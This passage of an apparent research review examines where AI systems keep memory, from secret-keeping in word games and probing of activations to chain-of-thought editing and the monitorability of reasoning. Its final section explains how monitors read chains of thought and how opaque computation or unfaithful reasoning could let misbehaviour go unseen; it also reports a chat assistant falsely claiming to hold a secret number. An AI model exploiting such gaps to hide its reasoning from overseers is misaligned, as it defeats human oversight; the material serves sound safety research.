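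Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. Only 13.5% of runs had no contradictions. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a stored object, but when they told the model the object at every step, the figure rose only to 21%, so most of the contradictions must have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

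### Consistent answers without a secret

A host can avoid contradictions without having a secret. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) shows this for Bulls-and-Cows. In this game, the host picks one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, it reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

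Suppose that before each reply, the host finds all the numbers that fit its earlier replies, picks one at random, answers as if that were the secret and then forgets it. It never contradicts itself, because the last number it used fits every reply so far, so at least one number always remains. Its games also look exactly like those of an honest host that draws its number at random at the start. If 30 numbers remain and 12 of them call for a certain reply, either host gives that reply with probability 12/30.

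The guesser averaged 5.92 guesses over 300 simulated games with each of the two hosts. A dishonest host that always gave the reply that ruled out the fewest numbers raised the average to 8.37, also without contradicting itself.

A single finished game therefore can't show whether the host had a secret. To find out, a tester has to go back to the same point in the game and ask different questions. A host that draws a new number for each reply will then sometimes confirm two different numbers, while the "planet" host will always confirm the same word.

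Real chat products can be much worse at this than the host that picks a new number each time. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number and first contradicted itself between its fourth and seventh replies. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the guesser tried it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right.

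### Forking the game

In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, a simple program played four turns against a model and then copied the conversation into several branches, so that every question started from the same point. In one branch, it asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fitted the game so far and included the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. It failed if it had already given the secret away during the game.

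Besides Hangman, they used a diagnosis task in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms, as it might for a medical student. They tested four open-weight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and memory:

| Percentage of runs passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
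| Hangman, best retrieval system | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, best retrieval system | 4 | 50 | 20 | 28 |
| Diagnosis, earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

These models write a hidden chain of thought before they reply. In the conversation-only condition, the program deleted it after each turn. The private note was a short text that the user couldn't see. After each reply, the program had the model rewrite the whole note, and it put the new version into the next prompt.

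The conversation-only scores on Hangman are about what a model without a secret could get by luck. If it answered each of the five questions independently and said yes a fifth of the time, it would pass 8% of runs (0.2 × 0.8⁴). The result also doesn't depend on forking after exactly four turns. When Baldelli and colleagues forked after two, four, six and eight turns, GPT-OSS 120B passed 8 to 18% of Hangman games with the conversation alone and 96 to 98% with a note.

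This is strong evidence that private memory helps these models, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have passed without it. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word. If it had used "planet" throughout every game and applied the rules correctly, it would have passed every time without private memory. These models could in principle have recomputed a fixed word, but they didn't do so reliably. Training might change that, although every game would then have the same answer unless something in the visible text varied.

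The models failed in different ways. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words. In the diagnosis task, both GPT-OSS models tended to reject every candidate, including the illness they named when asked to reveal the secret. Some runs ended with a model denying the secret it had revealed and confirming another. Qwen3 32B often named its illness openly in the diagnosis task, which probably explains why it reached only 18% even with a private note.

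The four retrieval systems, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, store pieces of a conversation and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. They were of little use in Hangman because the secret word had never been in the conversation. In one game, Mem0's notes recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter h and had six lives, but not the secret word. Storing public text can at most help a model recompute the same secret. This may be how Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50% in the diagnosis task, where the stored symptoms narrow down the illness.

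The note worked better when the program required an update after every turn. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of Hangman games with required updates, but only 12% when it could choose whether to rewrite its note. Keeping all the earlier reasoning makes a note unnecessary, but it took up about ten times as much of the context. The notes were typically under 100 tokens.

### Which chat systems keep their reasoning

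Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on commercial chat products in November 2025. Gemini 3 showed the user a summary of its reasoning, in which it chose "galaxy" as its word. By the next turn, when the user asked whether the word had an a, Gemini had lost that choice. Its new summary gave the word as "jungle", and it replied that there was no a.

Many systems no longer delete this reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide says that models released before GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default, but GPT-5.6 models do. The programming interface for older Claude models also ignored reasoning from previous turns, according to the AWS guide *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how current Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with the next message. Google's *Thought signatures*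 describes the equivalent for Gemini.

Such reasoning is still external memory, but it is private because the user can't read it, even though the encrypted copy may be on the user's own computer. Whether external memory is public or private therefore depends on who can read it, not where it is stored. A model with access to its earlier reasoning isn't a public-only agent, and it can choose a different word in each game without leaving any sign of the choice in the visible text.

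The model still has to write the secret down in its reasoning and receive that reasoning again on later turns. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. If a program switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 mid-game, Opus 5.5 has to continue without the secret word. If the program then switches back and still has the blocks, Fable 5.1 can read the word again, but the word may no longer fit the replies Opus 5.5 gave in between.

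These guides mostly cover developer interfaces. Anthropic says its own apps handle reasoning blocks automatically, but Kocakir and Ugurdag note that nobody has documented whether consumer voice products keep reasoning between turns. ChatGPT Voice played as if it had no stored number, though its mistakes could also have come from scoring guesses incorrectly.

Private memory lets a host keep a secret, but the user still can't tell whether the host has changed it during the game. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a way to check. A program outside the model draws the number, adds a long random string and stores both privately. It then shows the user a *hash* of the two, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It also scores the guesses. At the end, it reveals the number and the string, and the user recomputes the hash to see whether it matches. The random string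 prevents the user from finding the number early by hashing all 27,216 possibilities. Neither player can work out the number from the hash, so the host still needs the private copy.

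## Finding where a trained system keeps its memory

Forking a game of Hangman can show whether a model has a secret word, but not where the word comes from. It could come from a private note, from hidden reasoning that the program sends back to the model, or from the weights, if the model works out the same word at every turn. The same problem arises with any trained system whose behaviour depends on the past. Researchers usually start with the network's architecture and its *activations*, the numbers its units compute for a given input, but either can mislead them about where the memory is.

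### A feedforward agent can have memory

A feedforward network keeps nothing between inputs, but an agent with such a network can still respond to the past by using its surroundings as memory. Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent, for example, reproduced time intervals by moving its gaze along a path. Giving its network more hidden units barely changed its performance, as one would expect if the gaze, and not the network, limits how well the agent keeps time.

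An agent can use its surroundings as memory only if it can leave marks in them. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in arenas of 96 by 96 cells, where an agent saw only 9 by 11 cells at a time. When they replaced the 512-unit recurrent part of the network with a feedforward one, the agents did much worse. A good agent has to return to places it can no longer see, and it probably can't leave enough marks to guide it there.

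In the version of the timing task that Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) used in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, the agent can't store information in its environment. It receives a single number, which pulses at the start and end of the interval, and no action changes this number before the agent answers. Kabir and colleagues tested only recurrent agents, but an agent without internal state would have to fail. After the second pulse, its observation is the same whether the interval lasted 10 steps or 100, so its waiting times would follow the same distribution in both cases. The same feedforward network could therefore have memory in another version of the task but not in this one.

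### A recurrent agent may keep its memory elsewhere

Training rewards an agent for acting correctly, wherever it gets the information. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) point out that strategies that rely on the environment coexist with more internal ones. Safaie and colleagues' rats used the back wall of the treadmill even though their brains had many recurrent connections.

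Kabir and colleagues also built a three-dimensional task in which this could easily happen. The agent experiences an interval, travels down a track, and at the end turns left or right depending on whether the interval was short or long. On the track, it can point up to 15 degrees to either side, in steps of 7.5 degrees. A recurrent agent could measure the interval internally, turn slightly towards the correct side as soon as the interval ends, and keep facing that way. Its success wouldn't show that its internal state held the answer all the way down the track, whereas success in the version with a single number would, because there the agent has nowhere else to put the answer.

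Even if an agent fails without recurrence, a recurrent agent may keep some of its memory outside its recurrent state. The foraging experiment shows that recurrence is useful for something, but it compares two agents that trained separately and may have learned different strategies, so it doesn't show what the recurrent agent stores or where. Simmons-Edler and colleagues noticed that their recurrent agents returned to the starting point from time to time, possibly to get their bearings. If so, these agents relied partly on a landmark to keep track of their position.

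The recurrent state may also hold little about the distant past. Miller and Hardt's LSTMs had the capacity for long-term memory, but cutting off older text hardly affected their predictions.

### Reading the past from activations

In *probing*, a researcher records a network's activations in many situations and labels each recording with a fact of interest, such as the time since a cue. The researcher then trains a simple model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on new recordings. Most probes are linear, meaning they only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so that they can't do much processing of their own.

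Deverett and colleagues used an even simpler summary of the activity of 128 hidden units: its first principal component, the single weighted sum that captures the most variation. In the LSTM agent, this value rose steadily from the red cue to the yellow one, then fell back to its initial value over the same amount of time. After a longer interval, it fell from a higher point. A counter would behave this way, and neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys show a similar pattern.

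The feedforward agent's hidden units also reflected the interval, though less straightforwardly. They can't have stored it, because the network computes them from the current image alone, which depends on the agent's gaze. They can therefore carry no more information about the past than the image does. If a probe of such a network recovers information about the past, the current observation must contain that information, so the place to look for the memory is whatever produces the observation.

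A recurrent network's activations can also just follow its current input, so the rising and falling curve doesn't prove by itself that the LSTM counts. That explanation is less likely here because the LSTM agent kept looking near the cross during the interval, so its view held little information about how much time had passed. Resetting the LSTM's internal state partway through the interval would be a direct test. Suppose the interval is 50 frames long, and after 30 frames an experimenter sets the state back to what it was at the red cue. If the count is in that state, the LSTM should count only the last 20 frames, and the agent should then wait about 20 frames instead of 50. Deverett and colleagues didn't try this, or the matching test of moving the feedforward agent's gaze back.

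Even information that a network carries forward may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained recurrent agents on two tasks. In one, the agent had to choose which of two stimuli lasted longer. In the other, it saw one of two stimuli and, after a delay, had to choose the other one, which requires no timing. Time could be decoded equally well from agents trained on either task. Neuroscientists call a neuron a time cell if its activity depends reliably on the time since some event, and by this standard almost every unit in an untrained network was a time cell. The activity of a random recurrent network changes from step to step even without training, so time can be decoded from it.

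Lin and colleagues then split the agent into a network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Many of these agents failed to learn the second task. In those that succeeded, the reward network had many units that tracked time but almost none that distinguished the two stimuli. The action network showed the opposite pattern. Its oscillations differed between the stimuli, and almost none of its units ramped steadily up or down. Time mattered for estimating reward because later rewards count for less. A probe on an undivided network would have detected elapsed time without showing what the network used it for.

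### Testing whether the information is used

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses certain activations. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. This tests causation, whereas a probe only finds a correlation.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) compared the two methods where the right answer was known. He trained 15 small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols, in versions where the symbols revealed the hidden state anywhere from fairly clearly to hardly at all. All the models came close to the best possible predictions. A linear probe explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

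However, the probe did about as well on an untrained transformer, and better on a plain list of the last four tokens:

| How clearly symbols show the state | Probe error, trained | Probe error, untrained | Probe error, last four tokens | Effect of swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.072 |
| Hardly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

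The probe's success is therefore weak evidence of what the models had learned. For the last column, X sorted the activations into four groups, one for each hidden state, and replaced a model's activations at one position with those from another sequence. The column shows how much more the prediction changed when the replacement came from a different group than when it came from the same one. The effect is large when the symbols are clear and almost disappears when they are unclear, even though the probe still explained 78% of the variation in the unclear case.

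A swap shows that the network uses the information at that step. It doesn't show that the information lasts until the next step, since a transformer can recompute it from the text. To find a memory, an experimenter has to change a possible store after the event and before the agent needs the information.

### A test procedure

Suppose a language model with some recurrent layers controls the robot that sees a light at the start of a corridor and has to turn left or right at the far end. The program deletes old camera images from the context but keeps the model's notes. The robot could store the signal in its internal state, in its position near the left or right wall, or in a note.

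The light showed "left". The table gives the turn each hypothesis predicts if the robot has only that one store. "Random" means the turn no longer depends on the light.

| Test | Signal in internal state | Signal in position | Signal in notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the internal state | Random | Left | Left |
| Replay the run, but with the view from the right wall | Left | Right | Left |
| Change "left" to "right" in the notes | Left | Left | Right |
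| Delete the notes | Left | Left | Random |
| Delete the cache and rebuild it from the text | Random if only the cache held it, otherwise left | Left | Left |
| Keep the robot in the middle of the corridor from the start | Left | Random | Left |
| Prevent it from writing notes from the start | Left | Left | Random |

Rebuilding the cache is informative only if the program has dropped parts of the cache or of the text.

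Suppose the robot still turns left after the tester deletes its notes. It also turns left when the tester restores the notes and shows it the view from the right wall, and it turns left after a reset. The reset result counts against an internal state, so the robot probably has more than one copy of the signal. If its turns become random when the tester both deletes the notes and keeps it in the middle, but not when the tester does only one of these, then the signal was in both the notes and the robot's position. With three possible stores, there are eight combinations of intact and erased stores to try.

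When the copies conflict, the robot's behavior shows which one it follows. For example, if the notes read "right" but the robot is standing at the left wall, it can follow only the notes or its position.

A robot that loses its notes halfway down the corridor may see that it is next to the left wall and write "left" again. The tester should therefore erase the store just before the turn, or stop the robot from writing to it after it has been erased.

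A reset can also disrupt the robot just because it never experienced such a state in training. It's safer to replace its internal state with one from another run. The robot should then turn the same way as before if the light was the same in that run, and the other way if the light was the opposite. The tester also needs runs with both signals, because a robot that has lost the signal may always turn left, which looks like memory in half the runs.

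### Belief states in transformers

A transformer could store a summary of the past or recompute it from the text at every step. Several groups have looked for such summaries in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that every layer adds its results to at each position.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Together, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal, even when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

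Their second process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third that shows whether the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the model needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. If the activations reflected only the next-token prediction, they would look the same after a first bit of 0 as after a 1. The distances between activations closely matched those between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly matched those between next-token predictions (0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief state, so the regression needed activations from all the layers.

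X's results are a reason for caution, because recent tokens alone can reveal a belief state quite well. But Shai and colleagues found that the fit improved a lot during training, so their network had learned at least part of the pattern. They say they didn't directly test whether the model uses these beliefs to update itself as new tokens arrive. Their processes had at most five hidden states. For natural language, the belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

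Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets to its beliefs in Mess3. A recurrent system would combine its previous belief with the newest token. The transformer's attention instead starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token in the text:

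belief ≈ average belief + sum over tokens of (belief given only that token − average belief)

In one version of Mess3, a token's influence fell by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, so a token five steps back had about 5% of its original influence. The sum of these influences isn't quite the right belief, because each token contributes as if the others weren't there. The feedforward part of the layer then adjusts the sum to nearly match the right belief.

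The theory also correctly predicted when one attention unit would not be enough. If the hidden state is less likely to stay the same than to move to either of the other two, evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step. A token's influence then has to alternate between positive and negative as the token gets further back. One attention unit can't do this because its weights are never negative. Models with one unit did worse on these sequences, and models with two learned the predicted solution. So this transformer recomputes its belief from the text at each position rather than carrying it from one token to the next.

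### Tracking rearrangements layer by layer

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas studied a version of the cups problem. They trained language models, mostly one with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after each rearrangement, but never received their own answers as input.

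A model could apply the rearrangements one at a time, with one layer for each, or merge them in pairs, which doubles the number it can combine with each layer. These methods predict different results for a probe that reads the current arrangement from a given layer:

| Layer | Positions solved, one at a time | Positions solved, merging in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
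| 7 | 7 | all 100 |

Probe accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from merging. The patching results also fit merging. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the model gave a different final answer. They then restored the original activations for the first few positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In higher layers they had to restore exponentially more positions, because the information had already moved further along the sequence. They found no sign of a step-by-step simulation in any model.

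In the models that first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, a probe could read the answer from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the rearrangements that change it. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that only merged usually handled longer sequences better, but all of them became much less accurate beyond roughly the length of the training sequences.

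At position 64, the network merges the net effect of rearrangements 33 to 64 with that of rearrangements 1 to 32, which attention fetches from position 32. It recomputes the arrangement instead of carrying it forward from position 63, but it reuses partial results from earlier positions. If there is a key-value cache, it holds these partial results.

This also shows that a probe can fail on layers that contain information about the past. The lower layers at position 64 contain the net effect of the latest rearrangements but not the current arrangement, so a probe for the arrangement fails there.

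### Editing a chain of thought

If a model stores results in its chain of thought, changing the text should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, inserted mistakes, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots, then asked for an answer.

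The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its score on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information. Dots didn't help, though they do help some newer models.

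Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, repeated the cutting test with three recent reasoning models, keeping only cases where the reasoning clearly helped. A single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one, and the increase in confidence at this sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%. The reasoning after this point still contained checks and expressions of doubt, but the answer no longer changed.

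They also corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the decisive point | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. Removing it did have little or no effect, but corrupting half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases. The comparison with corrupting the earlier part also isn't quite even, because in that test they removed the later text, so the model couldn't use correct values from it.

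A test that only deletes text will miss some of the information a model takes from it, because the model may be able to work out a missing result again. If the result is replaced with a wrong one, the model may just use it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that cutting off the end of the reasoning did less harm than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied.

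A model usually recovers from an edit to its reasoning if it can continue reasoning afterward. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of changes to the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all nine could solve. The changes included inserting a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. When the model continued from the altered reasoning, in most cases it still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and noise could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

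This doesn't mean that the models stored their results elsewhere, because all but one of the changes affected a single step and left the question and the earlier steps in place. The exception, a paraphrase of the whole text, kept the content but still lowered accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to prompt a model to check its work.

A model might ignore the damaged reasoning and solve the problem again from the question. To test this, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also removed the question. Models, especially larger ones, still sometimes gave right answers after wrong reasoning. They must have got the information they needed from the damaged text, unless they had memorised the problem during training.

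Cutting off the reasoning can also make an important early step look useless. Suppose the second sentence sets out a plan and the ninth completes the calculation. The model can't answer after the second sentence, so the test attributes the answer entirely to the ninth. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids this by replacing a sentence with a different one, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the answers. Sentences that made plans or reversed an earlier step affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations, probably because the model can redo a calculation, while a different plan changes the steps that follow.

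Even then, one replacement may not be enough. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a deleted idea often reappears a few sentences later, like the robot's note. The paper's method therefore keeps removing the idea until a run never mentions it.

A model can also give right answers without storing anything in its text that a reader could use. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes small models trained on school maths problems paired with solutions to other problems. They still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid solution. They may have done the real calculation internally while writing irrelevant steps. In models trained on proper solutions, right answers followed invalid solutions less often, but still did so 31.6% of the time on the hardest problems.

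Asking the model can't replace these tests. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning, which changed its answers. When asked to explain the change, the model didn't mention the inserted text in more than 90% of cases with extreme hints.

### Model, tools and files together

Suppose two coding agents have the same weights, but only one has a file of notes that says "never delete the test data". If that agent leaves the data alone and the other deletes it, we can't explain the difference by studying the weights.

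Activations are more informative, but only after the agent has opened the file. A probe could then detect the rule inside the network, just as the hidden units of the feedforward timing agent reflected the time. A researcher who concluded that the rule was stored there might try to remove it by editing the network, but the rule would return the next time the agent read its notes.

A simple test is to swap the two agents' files. If their behaviour swaps too, the memory that matters is in the files. If it doesn't, the difference may come from the rest of the context. It may also come from the context manager, which may load the notes for one agent but not the other, and a note can't affect what the model does unless it enters the context window.

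Martin and colleagues propose a related comparison for reinforcement learning. They pair an environment with a copy that has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough randomness that no observation guarantees anything about the past. For a coding agent, one could likewise replace the contents of its notes file with notes of the same length and style from an unrelated project. This would remove only the information in the original notes, whereas deleting the file would also remove any benefit of having more text in the context.

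They also treat a robot's camera as part of its environment, since the designer chooses it separately from the policy, but one could just as well count it as part of the robot. When looking for a memory, testing both sides of this line matters more than where it is drawn. An evaluation that starts every run with an empty folder tests a coding agent without the notes it will have collected after a month of use. And if a company replaces the model but keeps the files, the new model inherits the old one's notes, including any false ones.

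Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded their agents' actions and surroundings together with the network's activity at every step, as neuroscientists do with animals. The equivalent for a language-model agent would be to save the exact text the model received at each step, the output of its tools and every change to its files. A tester can use this record to restart the agent from any point and change one store at a time.

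## Readable text and unreadable recurrence

Developers also read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. It can work only if the text contains what the reader is looking for. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that for hard tasks it has to. Their argument, spelled out, is:

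1. A transformer can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it writes a token, so during a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results.
2. What it writes means roughly the same to the model as to a human reader.
3. No other channel brings intermediate results back to the first layer.
4. So a person who reads the text can follow a long calculation, at least in outline.

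The conclusion applies only to work too long for a single pass through the network, and only to the results that later steps need. If a model can decide in one pass to delete a file, the text need not contain the reason. Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, and they warn that changes in how developers build models could make it less reliable.

### How much work fits between two tokens

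The first premise follows from the design of a standard transformer, in which a result can return to the first layer only as a token. But the premise leaves open how long a "long" calculation is. Counting layers gives a rough measure, though it's often unclear what counts as one layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the model as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. They treat some points, such as the tokens, as readable. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point.

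Only operations that have to wait for one another add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only two rounds, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the unit's response function | 2 |
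| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply the response function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 3 |

Its depth is 9. The same method works for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. In 22 of these, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text of up to 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 181 each. The input and output stages add 48, so the total is

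22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

This is an upper bound because the depth is defined as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and no practical method finds that circuit. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace almost any computation with a very shallow one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed another version of the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often do the work of several. For Gemma 3 1B they get 1,954 instead of 4,490, so two depth figures are comparable only if they follow the same rules. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers at each position and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

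depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers and a million tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth, but doubling the number of layers doubles it.

By this measure, a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens is hardly deeper than one that answers at once, because the count restarts at every token. Summaries, notes and messages between agents also add no depth if they are text, but a memory that stores activations does. If a model can read such a memory, compute further and write the result back, each stored item can build on the one before, so the depth has no fixed limit.

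Complexity theory gives the first premise some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in a fully observable environment. This matters because many of the behaviors people most want to catch, such as a long-term effort to gain power, seem to require a model to develop a plan and revise it many times. But as with the five cups, the theory is about problems of unlimited size. It doesn't show that any particular plan would take more than a few thousand operations in a row.

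### What counts as readable

A depth figure depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or by looking at how training shaped the text. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, so its words should mean roughly what they mean to people. But reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards text that leads to right answers, whether or not anyone can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still has the stronger influence, but that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

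Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. Under their rule, a point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people understand, such as text, code or images, at that point.
- The model outputs only tokens that got their meaning from this pretraining, apart from a few special ones with a known purpose.
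- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

They add that training must not send error signals back through a token as if it were an adjustable number. Their other conditions already forbid this, but they think it's an especially likely way for text to lose its human meaning.

The rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. A low depth is therefore evidence for the first and third premises, but not the second.

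The second premise needs tests on the trained model, and the tests in earlier sections gave mixed results. Paraphrasing the text can lower accuracy for harmless reasons, so some researchers first train the model on the reworded text. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A base model learned to do tasks about equally well from a trained model's original reasoning and from paraphrases of it. This suggests that the reasoning was useful mostly because of its ordinary meaning, though the experiment can't rule out rare exceptions.

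Readable results don't always show how a model got them. If one line reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", the reader learns that the answer changed, but not why.

Text can also work as external memory without being readable. In abstract chain of thought, developers add new tokens to the vocabulary, and training determines how the model uses them. The model still stores its results outside the network, in a sequence of tokens that a program can save, copy or delete. But the tokens have no meaning to humans, so Sheffield and colleagues add up the depth of all the steps.

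### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

The choice of readable points makes an especially large difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that doesn't write one token after another. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a list of numbers. This list is a mixture of the network's codes for all possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, computed its depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between rounds:

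| Model | Readable points | Depth (upper bound) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the prompt and the finished text | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | Also what passes between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The high figure is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To find out which assumption is better, Engels and colleagues removed most of the mixture and tested the model on programming, maths and science problems. It did as well as before when they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Most tokens above the 3% limit were guesses at the final text, matching or resembling the token that ended up in that position or nearby. The lists of eight contained many arbitrary tokens, because the model had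 often already assigned most of the probability to one token.

This is good evidence that the model depends on little hidden information between rounds. However, the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could carry more information than the words themselves. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in tests of whether a reader could extract information from each model's text. They warn that this may not hold for a model with a different design or much more reinforcement learning.

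Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep, because the mixtures are not tokens from pretraining. The two assessments are compatible because Engels and colleagues describe what one trained model does, while the Redwood rule is for judging what a design would allow before anyone trains it.

### Repeating layers and passing values on

The third premise is that only tokens carry results back to the first layer. Some newer designs are called recurrent, but not all of them violate this premise.

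A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If 60 layers run four times, a calculation can pass through 240 layers. Between tokens, it works like an ordinary transformer. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, and cached results can be used only by layers or rounds later than the ones that produced them. Looping therefore allows more computation per token without giving the network an internal state that it updates over time.

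A model can instead pass its hidden values from one token to the next. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the last layer's values back into the first layer in place of a token. After 1,000 such steps, a value can be the result of 1,000 consecutive passes with no text in between. This restores an internal state over time, like the one in Elman's network.

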